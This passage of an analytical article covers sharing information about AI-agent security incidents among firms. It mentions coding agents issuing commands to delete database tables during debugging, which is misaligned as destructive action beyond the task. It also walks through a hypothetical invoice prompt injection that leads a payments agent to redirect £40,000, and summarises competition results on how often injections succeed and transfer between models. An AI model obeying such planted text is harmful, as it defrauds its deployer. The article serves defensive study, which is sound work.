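# Sharing information about security incidents among firms that deploy AI agents

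## What do firms share when an AI agent causes a security incident?

In computer security, information sharing is the ongoing and usually voluntary practice of firms telling each other what they know about attacks and how to stop them. Firms have long done this for ordinary software but are only starting to do it for AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Many firms run agents on the same few models and connect them to the same business software, so an attack that works at one firm has a fair chance of working at another.

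In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses a purchasing agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent opens each invoice, matches it to an order and queues a payment. One day an invoice arrives that seems to come from a regular supplier. Below the last visible line, someone has written in white type on the white page that the supplier has changed banks and that the account on file should be updated before payment. The agent reads this with the rest of the invoice, replaces the bank details in the supplier's record and queues a £40,000 payment. The retailer finds out three weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

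This is a prompt injection, an attack in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. David C explains why it works in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the outside text as one sequence of words and predicts what should come next, and nothing inside the model marks one part as instructions and the other as data.

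The retailer here is the deployer, the firm that uses the agent in its own business. The developer is the firm that trained the model. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions and memory and records what it does. The trace is that record, a step-by-step log of inputs, outputs and tool calls. Justin Boitano, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

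An agent's logs may not show what went wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain note that tools may act outside the part of the system that the deployer monitors, and that agent logs are often long, repetitive and loosely structured. Their guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, includes a scenario similar to the invoice case. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's broad permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The retailer's trace would likewise show an authorised agent making an authorised change, and an investigator would have to read the text of the invoice to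 find the problem.

### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

An incident is an event in which someone attacks or misuses an agent, or the agent malfunctions, and a breach of security follows. The invoice case became an incident when the bank details changed, whether or not any money left. If the accounts software had refused to let the agent edit the supplier's record, the same invoice and the same behaviour by the agent would have been a near miss, because there would have been no breach. The vulnerability in both versions is that the agent reads text from strangers and can try to change where money goes. It existed before the invoice came, and it will remain after the refund unless the retailer changes something.

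Definitions of "incident" vary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems for reporting AI flaws, defines an incident as a real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses, and notes that no agreed definition existed as of July 2025. These differences make it hard to compare incident counts between firms, since a firm that counts its near misses will look worse than one that does not, even if both run the same agents and face the same attacks.

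Some of the most useful knowledge comes from events that no firm would log under either heading. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off the requirement that a person approve each of their coding agent's commands, on machines that held credentials for live company databases. During routine debugging, two of the agents issued commands to delete a database table. Both tables were scratch copies that the developers had recently made and planned to rebuild, so the company lost nothing and recorded no incident. But nothing in the set-up would have stopped the same command against a table that mattered. The case comes from a security firm's confidential client records, and the paper presents it as an illustration, with no claim about how common such set-ups are. If the company shared only its recorded incidents, other firms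 would not learn about this risk from it.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable thing for firms to share. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, he says that breaches make headlines anyway, but a case where an agent probes a boundary and fails "never gets published".

### Four kinds of knowledge

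The US standards institute NIST (2017) listed five types of threat information: indicators (technical signs of an attack), attackers' methods, alerts, intelligence reports and recommended tool settings. For incidents involving AI agents, it helps to sort what firms share by what a recipient can do with it, into indicators, attack methods, root causes and tested defences. How long each type stays useful depends mainly on how hard it is to change what it describes.

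Indicators are technical signs that others can search for. In the invoice case, they include the fraudulent account number, the sender's address, the file's fingerprint and the exact wording of the hidden sentence. Almost anyone can use them, including banks and firms that run no agents, because a mail filter or payment system can check a list automatically. They also go out of date fastest. Saving the invoice again with a trivial change gives it a new fingerprint. The wording doesn't last much longer. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The account number probably lasts longest, since opening another bank account takes some effort. The list is most useful in the first hours or days, while the attacker is still sending the same materials to other retailers.

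An attack method is a more general description of the attack: the attacker hides an instruction in a supplier document, telling an agent that handles payments to change the payee. Security teams can use this description if their agents read documents from outsiders and can change payment records. Developers can also use it to train the next model to resist the attack. The description still applies if the attacker changes the wording or bank account. A model update may stop a particular version of the attack, but the general method should keep working for years if David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

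Root causes explain why the attack succeeded at this firm. The retailer's harness put the invoice text into the same prompt as its own instructions, the agent had permission to edit supplier records, and no person or program checked a change of bank details before the next payment. This information is most useful to firms with the same arrangement and to the suppliers of the model, the harness and the connector (the software that links the agent to the accounts system). It stays accurate until the arrangement changes. Salomon and colleagues' central argument is that one unchanged combination of permissions and missing checks can lead to a deleted table in one session and a leaked credential in another, so a rule written against the first event will not cover the second.

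Root causes are also the hardest of the four to establish, because an investigator needs the trace, the permissions in force at the time and the exact model. Longpre and colleagues found that to repair a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, the channel the user reached it through and the location. Most of the twelve reporting systems they surveyed ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

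The last kind is a defence that someone has tested against the attack. The retailer might share a rule that holds any change of bank details until an employee has telephoned the supplier on a known number, or a harmless copy of the invoice that other firms can use to test their own agents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which announced a plan for an exchange of agent incidents, lists reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations that such a body could publish. A firm could apply these almost directly if it used the same harness, but would otherwise have to adapt and retest them.

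How long a defence lasts depends on whether it relies on the model's behaviour. The telephone rule works outside the model, so it will survive model updates. An instruction telling the agent to ignore requests inside invoices depends on how one model version responds, so the firm should test it again after every update. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that current tests of agent security may be sensitive to small changes in wording and may only partly cover real conditions. Firms should therefore treat a defence shared without the model version, the date and the test behind it more as a suggestion than as a proven fix.

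### Sharing, reporting and response

Firms can share the same facts for quite different reasons. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, compares three activities that people often treat as one. The Forum is an industry body of large developers, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about frontier AI risks with one another. The last row of the table applies the three activities to the retailer.

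| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
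| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |
| The invoice case | The retailer describes the hidden-text method to other retailers | The retailer notifies a regulator, if a law requires it | The retailer suspends the agent, restores the bank details and calls its bank |

In practice, the retailer responds to the incident first, and that response produces most of the information it could later share or report. The Forum is mainly concerned about mixing legal reporting duties with voluntary exchange. If joining a sharing group can trigger a duty to report, firms will limit what they tell the group. If the legal threshold for reporting is too low, authorities receive so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find. The Forum concludes that firms should generally share near misses and early warning signs through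 voluntary channels. It also cautions against setting deadlines on the assumption that a firm has already found the root cause, because this leads to premature and unreliable reports.

The brief is written from the developer's point of view. It describes developers, researchers, governments and civil society sharing information with each other, with the affected developer's staff expected to lead the response. In the invoice case, the retailer would lead, and it holds the best evidence: the invoice, the permissions it granted and the altered supplier record. The developer might see the text that passed through its model, but would have no reason to know the new account number belonged to a thief.

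### Why software vulnerability notices fit badly

Firms already have a common way to share information about flaws in ordinary software. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives publicly disclosed flaws a number and a short record. The supplier releases a corrected version, and firms use scanners to find machines that still run the old one. They can act on a CVE record while knowing almost nothing about the firm where the flaw first caused harm.

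The retailer would struggle to fill in such a record. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require it to name at least one affected product, and it is hard to say which product failed because the harm came from the combination. The model followed an instruction in its input, the email connector delivered an email, and the accounts software accepted a change from a user with permission to make it. The rules also advise against issuing numbers for well-documented settings that an authorised user changed from the default, which would cover a retailer that had switched off a confirmation step. The same advice applies to products that were never publicly available, such as an agent the retailer built for its own use.

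A firm may also fail to reproduce an attack by chance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, partly because models choose their output with some randomness and partly because the surrounding context varies. Suppose the hidden sentence works on one attempt in twenty, independently each time. A second firm that hears of it and tries it ten times on its own agent has a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing happen (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An attacker who sends it fifty times has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Failure to reproduce a flaw is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, though it is decent evidence for ordinary software, and a warning needs to include how often the attack worked and in how many tries.

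David C contrasts prompt injection, which has no complete fix, with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing the text to the database in a form that it can never treat as a command, but language models have no equivalent. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) makes the same point about AI flaws more widely, but concedes that some flaws in ordinary software can't be patched either, and that defenders manage those by blocking known exploits and adding layers of protection. The CVE rules don't require a fix before someone assigns a number to a flaw. But when a notice comes without a fix, each recipient has to rework its own permissions and checks, and a standard record contains little that would help with that.

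Flaws in agents can still receive numbers under this system, and the rules forbid anyone to refuse one merely because the technology is AI. Salomon and colleagues themselves cite two numbered and patched flaws in coding agents, one in the confirmation step of Anthropic's Claude Code and one in the permission checks of the Zed editor. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists 32 catalogued vulnerabilities in the class of weakness that covers prompt injection. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the CERT Coordination Center, which handles flaws that affect several suppliers, can issue numbers for AI flaws that reach it through the FLARE-AI reporting form.

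NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers suit discrete, fixable weaknesses in the software around a model, and that a number for a model's general susceptibility to manipulation would give users nothing to act on. That seems about right for the invoice case. If the retailer's connector was supposed to strip invisible text and failed to, a CVE notice would work. Krell's remark to Infosecurity Magazine that agent failures leave "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish" is too sweeping for a defect like that, but it holds for the rest of what the retailer learned, such as the risky combination of permissions and the attack's success rate.

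That remainder reaches another firm only if the retailer chooses to share it, and the Linux Foundation observes that firms today often investigate AI incidents internally and keep the lessons there. The retailer might understandably be reluctant, since writing up the case takes staff time and may embarrass the company. The warning protects other people's money, so the retailer gains only if others warn it in turn. Whether sharing is worthwhile for society also depends on how many other firms the warning protects and what attackers learn if it leaks.

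## Why do agents at different firms fail in the same way?

A warning about the invoice attack protects another firm only if that firm's agent is also vulnerable to it, which depends on what the firm has in common with the retailer. Failures at different firms are correlated when a shared cause makes them occur together more often than chance would predict. That cause may be the model, a training method that several models share, a connector or other outside service, a software package, or a default setting in the harness.

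The idea comes from research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in 2021 that employers who all screen applicants with one algorithm can end up worse off as a group. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied whether systems built from shared components tend to reject the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this in a simulated job market. Up to 20 firms ranked real résumés against a job description, and each interviewed its top quarter. If all 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20 per cent got none. Part of that gap reflects real differences between applicants, since a weak applicant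 ought to fail at most firms. But when one firm's model misjudges a good applicant, the next firm's model is also more likely to do so than if their errors were independent.

### The same model

When two deployers rent the same model from a developer, the same trained network processes both firms' inputs. If the model tends to follow an instruction hidden in one firm's inputs, it will tend to follow the same instruction at other firms too. Usually only the developer can retrain the model.

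Agents at different firms do not always fail in the same way, and even an attack that has worked on a model often fails when repeated on it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, code files, web pages and other material that an agent would read. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, its reply to the user also gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each of the 13 models. The organisers later replayed a selection of these attacks on the same models they had beaten. Many failed the second time, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

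So a firm with the same model and set-up as the retailer might well escape one copy of the invoice, but probably not repeated attempts.

Two firms that name the same product may also be running different models. In the same replay, 45 per cent of the collected attacks worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Settings also matter, though less. On Kimi K2, a Chinese model, 35 per cent of the attacks worked when it answered directly and 30 per cent when it reasoned first. A developer's update can therefore weaken an attack at many firms at once, if they all install the update.

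### Models trained in similar ways

Buying from a different developer removes only some of the shared risk. Developers train their models on overlapping text, and some build on the same openly published models. They also all train their models to follow instructions, which is what prompt injection exploits.

Kim and colleagues measured how similar the resulting mistakes are. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models matched 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with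 33 per cent if their errors were random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often on both leaderboards, and so did models with the same underlying architecture on Hugging Face, where that information was available. Pairs of accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced link between the two. A firm that had bought both to spread its risk would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

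Mistakes in a leaderboard's answer key could explain part of the result for accurate models. When the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be scored as making a shared error. The better the models, the larger the share of their recorded errors that comes from the key. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when models rated résumés and people supplied the reference ratings. Still, none of these tasks involved an agent using tools or an attacker trying to mislead it.

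Kim and colleagues consider only cases where both models failed, and ask whether they failed in the same way. But a firm that hears of an attack elsewhere also wants to know whether its own agent would fail at all. Competitions in which people attack agents come closer to answering that, because the organisers can take an attack that worked on one model and replay it against all the others.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the larger of two such contests. Over a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules. The researchers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One attack per task caused a violation in 20 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending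 on the model. With ten attacks per task, the figure for most models approached 100 per cent. These figures include attacks that had already beaten the model under test, so they somewhat overstate how well attacks transfer between models. Clearer evidence of transfer is that one attack template, with only the harmful request changed, worked on between 33 and 58 per cent of tasks for five models from three companies. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

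Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer in more detail by replaying 2,679 successful attacks on their 13 models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL 235B, an openly published model from Alibaba. The table shows that transfer was lopsided.

| Attacks that had beaten | How often they worked on Claude Opus 4.5 | How often they worked on other models |
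|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% on replay | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that succeeded against the most resistant model usually worked on the rest, but those that succeeded against a weak model seldom worked on a strong one. The 2.5 per cent success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 slightly overstates how often attacks transferred to it from other models, because 44 of the 2,679 attacks had first succeeded against Opus 4.5 itself. If half of those worked again, they account for about a third of its failures, and attacks from other models succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time.

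Deployers can therefore learn a good deal about their own risk from which model an attack first worked on. If the retailer ran one of the models most resistant to attack, firms using nearly any other model should take the warning seriously, but if it ran one that was easy to attack, firms using the most resistant models have less reason to worry.

The contest's percentages are inflated partly because participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for the next. They also knew the agent's whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would seldom know. The models date from 2025, and the gap between the two Gemini versions shows how fast the percentages can change. The lopsided pattern seems more likely to last than any particular percentage. Zou and colleagues saw the same tendency in the earlier contest, with mostly different models.

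Studies differ on whether attacks written by software work across models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that automated attackers also succeeded against models they had not trained against. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attacks tuned on openly published models did not carry over to the leading commercial ones. It also concluded that the meaning of the planted text matters more than its exact wording, which may explain why the results differ. A plausible request from a supplier might fool many models, but an attack that depends on the quirks of one model's internals is unlikely to work on others.

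### The same connector or outside service

When firms use the same model, an attacker still has to get hostile text to each firm's agent, but a shared connector can make that step unnecessary.

A firm that wants an agent to read its customer records typically gives the connector's supplier an access token, a string of characters that lets anyone who presents it in without a password. The supplier stores the tokens of all its customers, so a thief who gets into that store can enter many firms' accounts without deceiving any agent, whichever models the firms use.

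This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes a statement about the theft from Drift's owner, the sales-software company Salesloft. According to the statement, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, at times between March and June, and later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

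*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation. From about 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep their sales and support records, and then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and they advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift as compromised.

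Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the affected customers, published an unusually full account of the intrusion (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days working out how the company organised its records. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after they had cancelled the tokens. Cloudflare found 104 keys to its own services in the stolen text. It had seen no suspicious use of them, but it replaced them all. Customers may paste keys into support cases when they ask for help, so a theft from one firm can give the intruder access to the systems of that firm's customers, even if they have never used Drift.

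The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and Cloudflare wrote of hundreds. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). The true number is probably between Google's figure, which may include firms whose data the intruder never took, and the 22 confirmed cases, which leave out firms that kept quiet.

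### The same software package

Firms also take on shared risk through the code they install on their own machines. LiteLLM, for example, is a free software library that lets an application send requests to models from many developers. Some firms have it without knowing, because agent frameworks and other packages install it as a component.

On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two releases of LiteLLM containing hidden malicious code to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The code searched the host machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attacker. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the LiteLLM team used to check its own code. Someone had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes the attacker used credentials stolen through it to publish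 the releases.

Credentials stolen in one supply-chain attack can enable the next. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the compromised LiteLLM releases to a campaign that began with Trivy on 19 March and reached another package, Telnyx, on 27 March. A firm that uses only one of these packages might still be harmed by a weakness in another.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says that the releases were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, published the day after the attack, reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published nine days after the attack, reports 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because its staff handled the reports and removed the releases. Most of the difference in download counts comes from the length of the window, since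 FutureSearch's count averages about 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's about 780.

None of these is a count of firms. A company's automated systems may install the same package many times a day. A contributor to the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* pointed out that some downloads come from mirrors, computers that copy every package automatically. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. That is plausible given the number of downloads, but Mercor gave no basis for it and had an interest in appearing to be one of many.

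The speed of the attack is better established. Programmers normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, so a malicious version can reach many of them even if it is available only briefly. The first report reached PyPI 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. According to FutureSearch, the attack was noticeable because a bug made the malicious code keep starting new copies of itself. Without the bug, the attack might have gone undetected for longer.

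### The same default settings

A supplier of agent software has to choose default settings. Suppose the retailer's harness lets agents edit supplier records unless someone switches this off. Most busy customers would probably leave it on, and the invoice attack could then succeed at firms that have never dealt with each other and run different models. The attacker doesn't have to break into the software supplier, and the harness may be working as its makers intended.

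The LiteLLM attack shows how much one default can matter in ordinary software. Python's standard installer fetches the newest version of a package that fits the request, unless the programmer "pins" the package by naming an exact version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and would have fetched the newest version. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 other packages that list LiteLLM as a component, or 88 per cent, would have accepted the malicious releases. The share of installations at risk was lower, probably because a cautious firm can pin its own versions even when the packages it uses are permissive.

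Defaults also contributed to the Drift theft. Salesforce lets a customer refuse connections from unfamiliar internet addresses, which would make a stolen token useless to most thieves. But the customer has to set this up, and CyberScoop reports that many companies don't, because the work is manual and often needs help from every supplier involved.

Both cases suggest that even firms with security staff often leave a risky default in place when changing it takes effort. They are only indirect evidence about the permission settings in an agent's harness, because neither case involved one.

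For the same reason, a better default can protect many firms. PyPI recommends that programmers set their installers to ignore any release less than, say, three days old. This setting would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI removed within hours. It would also delay urgent repairs by three days, so PyPI advises firms to pair it with a tool that lets security updates through.

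### Why the same flaw harms one firm and spares another

The same cause can do different amounts of harm at different firms. In the Drift theft, the intruder had the same kind of access token for every firm. Cloudflare lost the text of its support cases. Elastic, a search-software company, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that the intruder might have reached one email account. The intruder got nothing from Okta, an identity-software company. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that someone tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses.

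Okta sells access-control products, so it has a commercial reason to praise access controls. But the logic of the defence is simple, and other firms could probably have used it. After a similar attack through another supplier, Okta noted in *First Drift, now Gainsight* that both suppliers had made their address ranges available beforehand.

Whether the malicious LiteLLM releases harmed a firm depended on how it had installed and used the library. Customers who ran the official packaged version of LiteLLM's server were safe, because its makers had pinned the components to fixed versions. Firms that installed nothing new that day were also safe. According to FutureSearch, one of the two malicious releases ran its code during installation, while the other ran it only if the firm used LiteLLM's proxy server, which passes requests on to the models. Two firms could therefore have installed the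 second release and only one of them would have lost its passwords.

Even for a single model, the agent's job affects whether an attack succeeds. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, but their attacks succeeded about twice as often when it operated a screen with mouse and keyboard as when it called tools directly. The tactics that worked best against coding agents were mostly different from those that worked best against agents doing other jobs. A software company's warning may therefore be of limited use to a retailer that uses the same model.

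Permissions and human checks then determine how much damage a successful attack can do. A retailer would lose no money to the hidden instruction if its agent couldn't edit bank details, or if its staff telephoned suppliers before any change. The Drift and LiteLLM cases don't show whether human checks work, because both attacks bypassed the points where a person might have stepped in.

These differences make harm less correlated than exposure, but relying on them would be a mistake. Only 12 per cent of the packages that depended on LiteLLM excluded the malicious releases, and many other firms had not restricted addresses as Okta had. Firms that escaped harm still have useful information to share. Cloudflare recommended address restrictions after its breach, while Okta could report that its own restriction had stopped this intruder.

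## How much is another firm's warning worth?

A firm that hears of an attack elsewhere needs to know how likely it is to have the same flaw and whether it can still act before it is attacked too. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much each factor matters.

### How correlation changes the odds

A firm is "exposed" if an attack that uses a particular flaw would succeed there. Suppose that every firm has the same probability p of being exposed, and that exposure at any two firms has correlation r. If r is 0, knowing whether one firm is exposed doesn't help predict whether the other is. If r is 1, either both firms are exposed or neither is.

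Now firm A reports an attack that used the flaw, so A was certainly exposed. To find the chance that firm B is exposed too, write 1 for an exposed firm and 0 for any other. Each firm's number then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The covariance of the two numbers is the probability that both firms are exposed, minus the p² that independence would give. Correlation is covariance divided by variance, so:

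P(both exposed) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Dividing by p, the probability that A is exposed, gives the chance for B once A's exposure is known:

P(B exposed, given A exposed) = p + r(1 − p)

If p = 2 per cent and r = 0, the probability that B has the flaw is still 2 per cent after the warning. B now knows that the flaw exists, but has no more reason than before to think it has the flaw itself. If r = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98, or 51 per cent.

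Whether B should act can depend on this difference. Suppose that an exposed firm would lose £40,000, as in the invoice case, and that checking for the flaw and fixing it costs £2,000 in staff time. With no correlation, B would spend £2,000 to avoid an expected loss of £800, and could sensibly ignore the warning. With r = 0.5, the expected loss is £20,400. The check breaks even when the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, which requires a correlation of only about 0.03. So a deployer doesn't need strong evidence that agents fail together before it acts on a warning, as long as the check is cheap compared with the loss.

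### The same average with much worse extremes

Correlation also changes what can happen to a whole group. Among 100 firms, the expected number exposed is 100 × 2 per cent = 2, whatever the value of r. The variance is different. Each of the N firms contributes p(1 − p), and each pair adds its covariance, which gives:

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Raising r from 0 to 0.5 increases the variance from 1.96 to about 99 and the standard deviation from 1.4 to about 10.

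A standard deviation of 10 around an average of 2 means that usually no firms are exposed and occasionally many are. These numbers could arise if the 100 firms shared a component that had a flaw in about one case in 25. The flaw would give each firm a 51 per cent chance of being exposed, so about 51 firms would be exposed together, and without the flaw none would be. If the firms' exposures were independent instead, at least one firm would be exposed 87 per cent of the time, but ten or more would be exposed only about once in 30,000 cases.

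With r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the share exposed stays at about 10 percentage points however many firms there are. If the firms are independent, it falls from 1.4 points among 100 firms to 0.14 among 10,000. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, showing that a shared AI model creates a minimum level of risk for a group of agents, however large the group. Both work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language-model agents in financial markets, where each agent's errors also change the conditions that the others face. Neither paper establishes how large r is in practice. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting them to data from real deployments as an open problem.

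### Whether the warning arrives in time

Knowing that about 50 other firms are exposed is useful only if some of them can still be protected. Suppose that the attacker works through the exposed firms at a steady rate over W days. Firm A needs D days from the start of the campaign to detect the attack. Sharing takes S days, until other firms have a warning they can use, and each of them needs F days to close the flaw. A firm escapes if its turn comes after D + S + F days, so the share of exposed firms that the warning can save is:

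max(0, 1 − (D + S + F)/W)

The table applies this to 50 exposed firms, with different delays.

| Detection, sharing and repair | Total delay | Firms saved if W = 30 days | Firms saved if W = 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, 4 days, 1 day | 6 days | 40 | 0 |
| 1 day, 1 hour, 1 day | About 2 days | 47 | 30 |
| 21 days, 4 days, 1 day | 26 days | 7 | 0 |
| 1 day, 1 hour, 10 days | About 11 days | 32 | 0 |

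Cutting the sharing delay from four days to one hour saves 7 more firms in the slow campaign and 30 more in the fast one. A smaller cut can save no additional firms, though. In the five-day campaign, cutting the delay from four days to three would reduce the total time from six days to five, and the warning would still arrive too late for every firm. SAFE, the incident exchange that the Linux Foundation has announced, will need short deadlines to help against fast campaigns.

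In the third row, the retailer with the doctored invoice noticed the fraud after three weeks. By then most of the other victims would already have paid, so instant sharing would raise the number saved only from 7 to 13. For attacks that stay hidden this long, better detection would do more good than faster sharing. Sharing may also help with detection if several firms each hold part of the evidence. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (2022) reports significant economies of scale in the time a group needs to work out what a threat is.

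The last row assumes slow repair. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) uses time-based security, an older idea that compares how long a system's protection holds with how long its owner takes to discover an attack and react. In the public incident database behind that study, the average containment time was about 10 days, but people had filled in the field inconsistently, and the study concludes that many had probably entered the time their organisation took to recover. If repair really does take 10 days, even an immediate warning saves nobody in a five-day campaign. A firm that needs a fortnight to approve a change to its agents can't benefit from the speed of a fast exchange.

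In the Drift theft, the warning came too late to stop the main harm. The intruder exported data for about ten days, and Cloudflare heard from its suppliers five days after that. The warning still had some value, because Cloudflare could replace the stolen keys before anyone used them. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts every firm the attacker has reached as lost.

### Which assumptions matter most

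The length of the campaign, W, matters more than anything else in the timing formula, and the attacker chooses it. An attacker who knows that firms warn each other has a reason to hurry, so a good exchange could shorten W.

The sharp cut-off at zero comes from assuming that attacks occur at a steady rate. A real attacker might reach many firms early and the rest over a much longer period. If the average wait before an attack stayed the same but attacks became rarer over time (an exponential distribution), a warning with the original six-day delay would save about 34 of the 50 firms in the slow campaign, down from 40. In the fast campaign it would save about 5, up from none. A late warning is therefore rarely worthless, but the general lesson about speed still holds.

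The table also assumes that the attacker eventually tries every exposed firm, and that every firm receives the warning, believes it and repairs the flaw correctly. If half the firms ignore it, the savings halve. Firms have some reason to ignore warnings, since a deployer that spent £2,000 on each of 50 false alarms would lose £100,000, more than it lost to the invoice. Finally, the table assumes that attackers learn nothing from the warning, but they might if it leaked.

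The least realistic assumption is that r is the same for every pair of firms. Firms that use the same connector may be almost certain to share its flaws, while a firm without that connector is safe from them. Even among firms that use different AI models, attacks transfer more easily in one direction than the other. These differences mostly make sharing more useful, because a deployer knows what it runs. If the warning names the model version, the connector and the permissions involved, each recipient can replace the average of 51 per cent with an estimate much closer to 0 or 100.

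A single value of r also doesn't show how widely outcomes can vary. The 51 per cent would be the same if all 100 firms were exposed or spared together half of the time, and independently the other half. Then, when A reports an attack, either all 99 other firms are exposed or only about two are, with equal probability. An exchange that planned for the average of about 50 would be wrong every time.

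### What research on monoculture and insurance adds

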